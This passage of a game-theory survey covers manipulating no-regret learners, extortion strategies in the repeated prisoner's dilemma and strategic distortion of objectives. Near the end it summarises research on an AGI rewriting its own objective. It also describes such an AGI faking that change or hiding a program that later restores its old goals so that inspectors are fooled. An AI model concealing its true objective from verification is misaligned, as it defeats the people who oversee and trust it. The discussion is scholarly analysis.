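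The protection can also take a long time to work. Hartline gives an example in which the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner prefers Right when the opponent plays Up, but only by a small amount *ε*. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with a swap regret of *r* per round might let the opponent earn as much as *r*/*ε* per round. If *ε* is 0.01 and swap regret is 0.005 per round, the opponent could earn up to 0.5 per round.

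Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that low swap regret is also necessary for protection across all games. For any sequence of payoffs on which a learner would have a total swap regret of *R*, they construct a game in which the opponent has one action for each round, so it can recreate the sequence by playing its actions in order. In each round, the opponent's payoff is half of what the learner would have gained by making the best swap, so it earns *R*/2 in total. The opponent can't earn anything by committing to a fixed strategy, because a learner who best responds has nothing to gain from any swap.

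This opponent profits directly from the learner's mistakes, but real opponents may not. In some kinds of game, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect the learner. In a constant-sum game, it secures the learner about its value of the game, so the opponent can get only about what remains of the total. When the learner has only two actions, low regret also guarantees low swap regret. Apart from always playing one action, the only way to change its play by a swap is to exchange the two actions, and the gain from that is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other.

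But low swap regret isn't always enough to protect a learner whose private information changes from round to round, as the buyer's does. Mansour and colleagues show that such a learner can still be manipulated even if it runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each piece of private information it might have. They define a stronger condition that does protect it.

### Several learners and limited budgets

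Two learners can be manipulable together even if each has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an opponent and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner wants to match the opponent, and the opponent wants the learners to disagree. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to even odds and disagree about half the time. If it instead picks at random with fixed probabilities, one number will usually have come up more often by chance, so both learners lean towards that number and disagree less often.

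The opponent therefore does better by alternating than with any fixed strategy. The advantage may be very small. The proof guarantees a gain of only about 0.00001 a round, and the learners still match the opponent about half the time. Collina and colleagues also design algorithms that protect a group of learners in any game, even if the learners can't share random numbers. These algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. Collina and colleagues show that no efficient method can avoid this difficulty, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

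A bidder with a fixed budget faces a different problem, because it has to decide whether to spend now or save for later, and either choice can turn out badly wrong. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a budgeted learner low regret against every possible opponent, but Fikioris and colleagues show that it can still avoid manipulation. Their algorithm forecasts the opponent's play and best responds within the budget, and it corrects its forecasts separately for each kind of response it makes. The opponent then gets no more than about its Stackelberg value, adjusted for the budget. The learner also does nearly as well as it could have done whenever the opponent keeps to one mixed strategy for a long time.

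### How hard is it to plan the manipulation?

An opponent may struggle to find the best way to manipulate a learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that when the two players' interests are not directly opposed, no efficient method can always come close to the best plan against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof builds a game out of the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them. In the game, the opponent has to spend rounds activating a point before collecting a reward from it, and activating linked points pushes the learner towards actions that limit the reward. In zero-sum games, by contrast, planning is easy because the opponent can best respond to the learner's current probabilities in every round, and the learner's low regret ensures that no plan could do much better.

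In *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, Overman (2026) shows that planning remains hard in a class of games only slightly more general than zero-sum games, even though a Nash equilibrium can be found efficiently in this class. But when each player has only two actions, Overman finds that the best plan never needs to switch actions more than once. In one example, the opponent's first action gives it a payoff of 0 but teaches the learner to choose column 2, and its second action gives it a payoff of 1 whenever the learner chooses column 2. Against a slow learner, the best plan can be to use the first action for the first 20% of the time and the second action for the rest. This gives the opponent an average payoff of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the best constant strategy.

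I don't think these hardness results offer learners much protection. They concern finding a nearly perfect plan in the worst case, and an opponent may be satisfied with much less. In Hartline's example, the opponent only has to switch once, halfway through.

### Feigning a different objective

A leader that learns about its follower can also be manipulated. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which a defender decides how often to guard each of several targets and an attacker then chooses one to attack. Los Angeles Airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service, among others, have used scheduling systems based on such games. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, she can try different schedules and infer it from his attacks. But an attacker who knows she is doing this can act as if he wanted something else.

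In their example, the defender has one guard for two targets. She loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target. A successful attack gives the attacker 3 on target A and 1 on target B, and a failed attack gives both players 0.

| | Guard on A | Guard on B | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker behaves honestly | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attacker acts as if A were worth 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

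If the defender learns the truth, she guards A just enough to make the attacker indifferent between the targets. As in Conitzer's game, the calculation assumes that he then attacks A, which is the choice she prefers. If he acts as if both targets were worth 1, she splits the guard's time evenly, and he attacks A with twice the chance of success.

The deception lowers the defender's payoff by 0.25, from her Stackelberg value to exactly her security level. Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, an attacker can always do best by getting the defender to play the strategy that guarantees her security level, a strategy she could have worked out without learning anything about him.

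The proposed remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy for responding to whatever she learns. For example, she could guard B 1% less whenever the attacker appears to value both targets equally. To keep up the pretence, he would then have to attack B and get only 0.51, less than he gets by being honest. He could still tell a slightly different lie, such as acting as if A were worth 1.1, so a good policy has to allow for every objective he might pretend to have. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy by their measure, and a simpler rule of thumb for when the defender has no idea what the attacker might want. In randomly generated games, both left the defender significantly better off than ignoring the possibility of deception.

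## Can a player be extorted in a repeated game?

The opponents described so far exploited a learner by changing their play at the right moment. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also extort an opponent by following one fixed rule. The rule links the two players' scores so that the opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's even more.

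### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the usual payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, each player does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1, their security level, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

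If the same two players meet many times, each can make its later moves depend on what the other has done, so a player can gain by cooperating. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s.

Tit for tat is a memory-one strategy, which means its next move depends only on the last round. Four probabilities describe any such strategy, one for cooperating after each possible outcome. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help against a memory-one player, because for any strategy with a longer memory, some memory-one strategy would have led to the same average scores.

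### How extortion works

Suppose the extortioner chooses an extortion factor of 3. A player's surplus is its payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and the extortioner wants its own average surplus to be three times the opponent's. If $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score and $s_Y$ the opponent's, this means

$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

The last column of the table gives a strategy that Press and Dyson use for this purpose, written in 26ths.

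| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | First minus 3 × second | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the extortioner cooperated in the last round, its probability of cooperating drops from 1 to 22/26 or 13/26, a fall of 4/26 or 13/26. If it defected, the probability rises from 0 to 7/26 or stays at 0. The fourth column divided by 26 is therefore the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. These changes must average zero in the long run, because the probability of cooperating can't go above 1 or below 0. The fourth column therefore averages zero too, which means the extortioner's average surplus is three times the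 opponent's.

This argument holds however the opponent plays. Press and Dyson call these strategies zero-determinant because their proof sets a certain determinant to zero. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, credits Akin with proving that these strategies control payoffs even against opponents whose play depends on more than the last round.

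The opponent can still choose how large both surpluses are.

| Opponent's strategy | Extortioner's average score | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The opponent always gets a quarter of the total surplus, so it does best by maximizing that total, which means always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 a round, and the opponent earns (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Press and Dyson report the same scores. The opponent earns more than its security level of 1, but 1.09 less than under mutual cooperation.

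A higher extortion factor raises the extortioner's score towards a limit of 4.33. But it also lowers the opponent's best score towards 1, the score the opponent could get by always defecting, so the opponent has less reason to cooperate.

Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score. For example, a player who cooperates with probability 80% after mutual cooperation, 20% after mutual defection and 40% otherwise gives the opponent an average score of 2, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson show that a player can set the opponent's score anywhere from 1 to 3, but can't set its own. They suggest that a player could train the opponent to do almost anything by slowly varying the opponent's score.

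### Which opponents give in?

Press and Dyson expect extortion to work against what they call an evolutionary player, which adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and doesn't consider the extortioner's reasons. They simulated opponents that improved their scores in small steps against an extortion factor of 5. Every opponent reached the highest score available to it, 1.59, which gave the extortioner 3.94. They have no proof that this always happens. The result also depends on the opponent responding to the long-run effects of its strategy. A no-regret learner takes the extortioner's moves as given, so it would learn to defect and both players would get about 1.

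Press and Dyson argue that only an opponent with a theory of mind can do better, meaning one that believes the extortioner has a strategy and can change it. Such an opponent may refuse to cooperate in the hope of getting a lower extortion factor. The repeated game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which the extortioner proposes an unfair split and the opponent can reject it by defecting. At a factor of 3, always defecting instead of giving in lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

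But refusing helps only if the extortioner reacts to it. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy, the opponent can't do better than 1.91, however well it understands the situation. The extortioner is then effectively a Stackelberg leader.

A player also doesn't need a theory of mind to resist. Tit for tat has none, and Shulman (2012) points out in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it ends up in mutual defection against an extortioner. Shulman admires the mathematics but objects to claims that it shows selfishness beating tit for tat. An extortioner only avoids scoring less than its current opponent, and may still score badly, although "dominate" in Press and Dyson's title suggests otherwise. When Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament of about 20 strategies, an extortioner with a factor of 2 won more matches than any strategy except always defecting, but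 it came second to last in total points, ahead of only always defecting. Two extortioners who meet get only 1 each.

The folk theorem, a much older result, had already shown that patient players in a repeated game can reach many equilibria in which one gets more than the other, as D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) note in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*. The new discovery was that such a simple strategy could guarantee that its user never gets less than the opponent.

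Even that guarantee depends on the payoffs. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, study a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When only one player cooperates, their combined payoff is −1, compared with 0 when both defect. The combined payoff can therefore be negative over repeated play, and the extortioner then bears the larger share of the loss. This can happen against win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. An extortioner with a factor of 2 averages −0.45 against this strategy, while the opponent averages −0.23.

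### Do people give in to extortion?

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds for money, at €0.10 per point. Each student faced one of four computer programs and wasn't told that the opponent was a computer or how long the game would last. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning they took the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation and so never outscored the student. A student who wanted only money should have cooperated fully with all four.

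| Program | Its average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Extortionate, factor 3 | €0.192 |
| Extortionate, factor 1.5 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program. Students who played the harsher extortionate program earned an average of €7.65, but would have earned about €11.50 with full cooperation.

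Refusing to cooperate also hurt the extortioner. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student about €0.011 a round and cost the harsher extortioner €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, which could be motivated by anger or a wish for equality. Slow learning is a less likely explanation, because students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated and offered similar financial incentives. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) reanalyzes the data and also casts doubt on the idea that people adapt purely out of self-interest.

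The students may also have been reciprocating move by move without noticing the extortion. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected, so they would cooperate less with an extortioner, which defects more often. This habit would protect them from extortion much as tit for tat would.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested whether the result depended on the game's length and on what people knew about their opponent. They assigned 256 students to play about 60 or 500 rounds against either the harsher extortioner or the strongly generous program. They told half of the students that they were facing a fixed computer program, and the rest only that they had a fixed opponent.

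Extortion earned more than generosity only in the long game in which students knew they were playing a computer. There the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated with the two programs about equally often, and their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, slightly more than mutual cooperation would have earned it but well below the theoretical maximum of 3.73.

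In the short game against a known computer, the two programs did about equally well. When students didn't know that they were playing a computer, the generous program did better at both game lengths, and students cooperated less with the extortioner as the 500-round game went on. Lack of practice alone is therefore unlikely to explain the refusals in the earlier experiment. People may give in to a computer because they know that punishing it won't change its behaviour, or because they don't expect fairness from a machine. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way.

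### Do people extort each other?

A program can keep extorting without losing any money of its own, but a human extortioner loses money whenever the other player refuses to cooperate. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students with each other for 49 rounds. Some pairs had no prize for doing better than the partner. In others, one chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in the rest, either player could.

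Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the prize and 35% with it. Becks and Milinski found play resembling extortion only in the pairs with a prize. These extortioners didn't become more cooperative when their partners punished them, and they earned less from the game itself than generous players did in the pairs without a prize. Extortion paid only because of the €10 prize, which was more than the roughly €9.30 an average player in these pairs earned over all 49 rounds.

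The evidence that these players were using extortion strategies is weaker than the evidence that the prize made people compete. Becks and Milinski identified likely extortioners partly by whether they finished at least 10% ahead, and acknowledge that these players' behaviour did not strictly fit the definition. Knight, Harper and colleagues note in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2024) that applying the strict definition requires knowing all four of a player's probabilities, which an observer of 49 rounds can only estimate.

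Extortion can also be profitable without a prize if the players' positions are unequal. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found that extortion readily emerges when one player has more strategic power than the other. D'Arcangelo and colleagues studied a trust game, in which only the second player can get more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. The first player does best to cooperate as long as the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The second player can therefore extort the first by randomly cooperating, say, three-quarters of the time.

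In this experiment, players met a new partner in every round, and the first player received some information about the second player's past behaviour. Players chose a move each round in one version, and in the other they gave a computer a strategy to play for them.

| What the first player saw | Second players who beat mutual cooperation, choosing each round | Using a submitted strategy |
|---|---|---|
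| How often, or with what probability, the second player cooperated | 34% | 59% |
| Only the second player's last action | 0% | 0% |

The difference comes from what first players can observe. A first player who sees only a single defection can't tell whether the second player usually cooperates or always defects. If first players forgive defections, the second player gains by defecting every time, and if they punish them, the second player no longer benefits from extortion. But if first players can see how often the second player cooperates, they can accept 75% cooperation and punish anything lower. A visible record then has much the same effect as the binding commitment to a mixed strategy in Conitzer's game.

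First players accepted more unfairness than people usually do in the ultimatum game. When they could see the frequency or probability of their partner's cooperation, none whose strategy the researchers could classify insisted on full cooperation, and roughly a fifth would cooperate with a partner who cooperated only a quarter of the time. These results are compatible with the refusals that Hilbe and colleagues observed, because the game is different and first players met a new partner each round, so they had less to gain from punishing any one partner to change that partner's behavior.

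### Unbending strategies and what they cost

A player who never cooperates holds both scores to 1. Chen and Fu look for strategies that resist extortion but still reward fairness. They call a memory-one strategy unbending if extortioners score less against it the higher they set their extortion factor. An extortioner who wants the highest score should then lower its factor towards 1. At a factor of 1, it behaves like tit for tat and both players can get 3.

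Generous zero-determinant strategies have this property. For example, a generous player can ensure that it falls short of 3 by twice as much as the extortioner does:

$$3 - s_Y = 2\,(3 - s_X).$$

The extortioner also enforces its own equation, so the scores must satisfy both. With an extortion factor of 3, this is possible only if the extortioner scores 2.2 and the generous player scores 1.4. The table shows the scores for other factors.

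| Extortion factor | Extortioner's score | Unbending player's score | What the unbending player would get by always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit for tat) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 | 1.31 |

The last two columns show how much a player loses by refusing to give in. At a factor of 3, the unbending player gets 0.51 less per round than it would by giving in, or about 51 points less over 100 rounds. If the extortioner then becomes fair, the unbending player gets 1.09 more per round than it would have by giving in, and recovers the loss in about 47 rounds. If the extortioner never changes, the unbending player never recovers the loss.

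Some unbending strategies reduce the player's own payoff more. One of them, PSO Gambler, came from an optimisation algorithm. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting the other player, about 52% of the time after being exploited, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. According to formulas in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024), its payoff against an extortion factor of 3 is 1.30, which is 0.61 less than it would get by always cooperating. The extortioner gets 1.91 but could have got 3 by being fair.

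Press and Dyson assume that the extortioner's strategy is fixed and the opponent learns to accept it. Chen and Fu instead fix the opponent's strategy, and the extortioner learns to be fair. When both players adapt, Chen and Fu find that unbending players can still bring about cooperation as long as they keep some of their resistance. But if neither player adapts, both lose, as when a stubborn proposer meets a stubborn responder in the ultimatum game.

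A learner's starting strategy can also matter. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own score by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 4, and the learner never cooperates after a defection. Against one of their unbending strategies, a learner that starts out reciprocating cooperation more than one time in seven gradually learns to reciprocate it every time. If it starts below that rate, small improvements in its score lead it to stop cooperating altogether.

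Unbending players, who hold out against extortion, can do better in a population because they can cooperate fully with each other and with anyone else who cooperates. Chen and colleagues model players on a grid who play their neighbours and tend to copy successful strategies, though payoffs only slightly influence which strategies spread. If extortioners compete only with players who always cooperate, their long-run share approaches 50% as the extortion factor rises. When the unbending strategy PSO Gambler is also present, the extortioners' share approaches only 28%, while PSO Gambler's approaches 39%.

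## Does it help to pursue something other than one's real payoff?

An unbending player accepts a lower score against an extortioner because its resistance may lead the extortioner to play more fairly. A player that wants something besides its material payoff can benefit in a similar way if others can see this, because they will expect it to act differently and adjust their own behaviour. The player may gain more from that adjustment than the payoff it gives up.

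### A firm that likes selling

Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and production costs nothing, so this is the earlier quantity market with 1 in place of 12. If both firms maximise profit, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

Now suppose firm A values each unit it sells at 1/4 more than the money it receives for it. Whatever firm B produces, A wants to produce 1/8 more than a profit maximiser would. If B knows this, it cuts its own output, which leads A to produce still more. The second row of the table shows the result.

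| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| A adds 1/4 per unit, and B knows | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| A adds 1/4 per unit, and B doesn't know | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| Both add 1/5 per unit, and both know | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

A's distorted objective raises its profit from 1/9 to 1/8, its Stackelberg value. No other distortion could earn A more if B maximises profit, because B then best responds to whatever A produces.

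If B doesn't know A's objective, it keeps producing 1/3. A then produces too much and earns only about 0.095, less than if it had maximised profit.

If both firms can choose a visible distortion, each acts as if every unit it sells earned an extra 1/5, and each makes a profit of 0.08. Both would earn more if both maximised profit, but if only one gave up its distortion, it would earn just 0.071. Only the buyers benefit, because the price falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

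### Why a small distortion usually helps

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, study games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's objectives. A player's objective can be distorted away from its material payoff, for example by overconfidence or concern for the other player, and the degree of distortion can be positive, negative or zero. They prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every kind of distortion, a player facing an opponent with an undistorted objective gets a higher material payoff with some nonzero degree of distortion than with none.

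The proof separates two effects of a slight distortion *t*. In the duopoly, with $\pi_A$ for A's profit and $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the outputs, they are

$$\frac{d\pi_A}{dt} = \frac{\partial \pi_A}{\partial q_A}\frac{dq_A}{dt} + \frac{\partial \pi_A}{\partial q_B}\frac{dq_B}{dt}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing A's own output. It is zero at *t* = 0 because A is maximising its profit there, so a small change in its output has almost no effect on profit. The second term is the effect of B's response, which need not be zero. Here it equals (−1/3) × (−1/3) = 1/9.

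For example, if A adds 0.01 per unit and B doesn't respond, A loses 0.000025. If B does respond, A gains about 0.0011, more than forty times that loss.

The theorem doesn't mean that every distortion helps. A firm that undervalued its sales by 0.01 per unit would lose about 0.0011, and one that overvalued them by more than 1/2 would also earn less than 1/9. In zero-sum games, the second effect vanishes as well, because the other player is already maximizing its own payoff. A small change in its action therefore barely affects its payoff or its opponent's.

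The argument also fails when players have only a few possible actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who gets slight extra satisfaction from cooperating will still defect, so the other player has no change in behaviour to respond to. A large distortion may help in such games. Heifetz and colleagues cite a result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya that pure payoff maximisation is not evolutionarily viable in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games when players can see each other's preferences.

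Which distortions help depends on how the players affect each other. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) studies a population in which players meet at random and more successful types become more common. The population comes to consist of mildly spiteful players if higher output by one player hurts the other, as in the duopoly, and of mildly altruistic players if it helps the other. For instance, when each player's action raises the other's payoff by 0.4 times the product of their actions, players end up giving the other's payoff a quarter of the weight they give their own.

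### What if nobody can see the objective?

A distortion can't influence a rival who can't detect it. Ely and Yilankaya study this case in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (1997). In their model, players with different preferences meet at random, and evolution selects them by the fitness their actions bring. Ely and Yilankaya prove that the population's behaviour must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true fitness payoffs. Individuals' preferences may still differ from fitness, but only in ways that lead to the same behaviour. According to Heifetz and colleagues, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya likewise find that payoff maximisation is evolutionarily stable when preferences are completely unobservable.

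Heifetz and colleagues consider a case between these extremes, in which players see each other's objectives in some encounters but not others. Their formula gives the following long-run distortions in the duopoly.

| Share of encounters in which players see each other's objective | Extra value per unit sold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.105 |
| 10% | 0.022 |
| 0% | 0 |

Imprecise observation undermines distorted objectives less than no observation does. In a closely related market, Heifetz and colleagues let players see each other's distortion with a random error of limited size, and the population still converges to the same distortion as under perfect observation. They show this only for an example, because games with noisy observation usually have too many equilibria for their general proof to work. They also find that distortions survive when players can misrepresent their objectives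 but lose more payoff the bigger the lie. If lying didn't reduce their payoff, rivals would ignore any announcement, just as the proposer in the ultimatum game ignores a selfish responder's threat.

In repeated play, a rival that adapts may also respond to a distorted objective without knowing anything about it. Suppose B starts at 1/3 and then always chooses the best response to A's latest output. After seeing A produce 0.458, B cuts its output to 0.271, and A's profit rises from 0.095 to 0.124.

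But B may refuse to adapt, even if it knows that A overvalues sales by 1/4. If B produces 1/3 regardless, it earns 0.069, more than the 0.063 it gets by adapting, and A earns less than an ordinary profit maximiser would. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, criticise evolutionary models of preferences for ruling out strategies like B's by assuming that agents always play a Nash equilibrium for their subjective preferences.

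In their survey of this research, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude that evolution favours pure self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If players with the same rare preferences tend to meet each other, perhaps because they live close together, evolution favours players who also care about what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

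### Hiring someone with a different objective

A firm's owner can benefit from a distorted objective without holding it, by hiring a manager and paying them to care about sales. Economists call this strategic delegation, and Vickers and Fershtman each introduced it in 1985.

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd study owners who pay managers based on a weighted average of profit and sales revenue. Suppose each unit costs 1 to produce and the price is 2 minus total output, which gives the same profits as in the duopoly above. A manager whose pay depends 80% on profit and 20% on revenue acts as if a unit cost only 0.80. In equilibrium, each owner chooses these weights and earns 0.08. The managers therefore behave like firms that place an extra value of 1/5 on each unit sold.

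When firms compete on price, owners want their managers to sell less. In the earlier price market, both firms charged 4 and earned 16. If the owners can publicly penalise their managers for each unit sold, each chooses a penalty of 4. Both managers then charge 8, and each firm's profit before any payments to its manager doubles to 32. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) also finds that delegation makes competition over quantities fiercer and competition over prices more like collusion.

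This works only if managers know about each other's incentives or learn about them through repeated play. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, tests this using a rule that, from 2006 and 2007, made US public companies publish details of executive pay. In industries where a firm tends to retreat when its rival expands, as in the quantity market, about 15% of firms had tied chief executives' pay to revenue before the rule. Roughly another 10% began doing so in the first year of disclosure. The proportion that began doing so was over 15% among firms with above-median market shares, whose behaviour affects rivals most, and under 7% among the rest. Bloomfield finds no similar change in industries where firms tend to match their rivals' aggression.

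Rivals also seem to have responded by producing less. After the disclosure rule took effect, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's production costs, which Bloomfield uses as a measure of output. There was no such relationship before the rule. Bloomfield acknowledges that it is hard to classify industries by how firms compete and that other explanations are possible. But the timing is hard to explain if revenue-based pay served only to motivate executives.

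### Giving one's own software a false objective

People who delegate to a learning algorithm face a similar choice when they tell it what they want. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users whose no-regret learners play a game repeatedly on their behalf. They show that users can often gain by reporting false payoffs, even though the software tries to maximise whatever payoffs they enter.

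One of their examples is a variant of matching pennies, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

If both users tell the truth, the algorithms' average play approaches the game's only equilibrium, with Top in 2/3 of rounds and Left in 2/5. The row user earns 1/5 a round and the column user 1/3.

Suppose the row user reports that the outcome worth 2 is worth only 1. In equilibrium, the column algorithm's mixture must make the row algorithm indifferent between Top and Bottom. The column algorithm must now play Left half the time, because the reported payoff from Top against Left is lower. The row algorithm's mixture doesn't change, since it depends only on the column player's payoffs. The row user therefore gets the outcome really worth 2 more often, and earns 1/3 a round.

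The column user can also lie, and the result of mutual lying depends on the game:

- In this game, the equilibrium lies cancel out. The row user reports 3 in place of 2, the column user reports 1/3 in place of 3, and they earn 1/5 and 1/3 again. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every two-action game of this type.
- In a quantity market, both users usually lose. In an example equivalent to the duopoly above, with all profits divided by four, each earns 1/36 if both are honest. One user can raise this to 1/32 by understating their production costs, but if both do so strategically, each gets 1/50.
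- In a game where one user has an action that is always best, both can gain. That user can overstate the value of another action, which leads the opponent's algorithm to make a more favourable choice. In one example, the user's payoff rises from 2 to almost 3, and the opponent is also better off.

The opponent's algorithm doesn't need access to the false report, because it learns from the behaviour the report produces. But a user needs to know a lot about the other side's payoffs and algorithm to choose a profitable lie. In a companion study, Kolumbus and Nisan find that users gain by misreporting their values to their own bidding agents in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in these auctions have no reason to misstate their values.

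### Changing one's objective to escape blackmail

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad abilities at or above human level, that can rewrite its own objective. They expect it to do so if it predicts that the change will bring better results by its current objective, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its objective.

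In one of their examples, an AGI could give itself a large penalty for giving in to blackmail, so that a blackmailer who understood this would have no reason to threaten it. The shopkeeper from earlier could do the same if people could change their objectives so easily. Paying the racketeer costs 5 and losing the shop costs 50, so a shopkeeper who suffered an additional loss of 46 from giving in would rather lose the shop, even if the racketeer had committed to burning it after a refusal.

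Adopting the new objective is a gamble, because the racketeer may not notice or believe the change. If the shopkeeper would otherwise have paid 5, it is worth adopting only if the chance that the racketeer burns the shop anyway is below 10%.

Miller and colleagues also admit that blackmail is hard to define. A negotiator who will accept nothing less than $80 out of $100 looks like a blackmailer, but a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 doesn't. An AGI that defined blackmail too broadly would refuse ordinary trades and couldn't buy off an enemy when that was worthwhile. Two AGIs that had each made themselves unable to accept less than $80 of the $100 would both get nothing.

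The AGI must also convince others that its objective has changed. It could show them its code, or let a trusted program inspect the code and report only the objective. But the AGI would do even better, by its original objective, if it could fake the change or hide a program that later restored the old objective. Others would know this and be suspicious. Miller and colleagues expect AGIs to put effort into making their objectives easy to verify, but they don't show how an AGI could prove that it has no such hidden program.

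Repeated changes of objective can also defeat the original purpose. In another of their examples, an AGI that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt an objective that values the two equally. A powerful third AGI then demands that they value thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because, under their shared objective, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. Each change looked good to the first AGI when it made it, but it now opposes the only thing it originally wanted. It could have guarded against this by committing to refuse any later change that was bad for paperclips, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

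### Giving threats a harmless target

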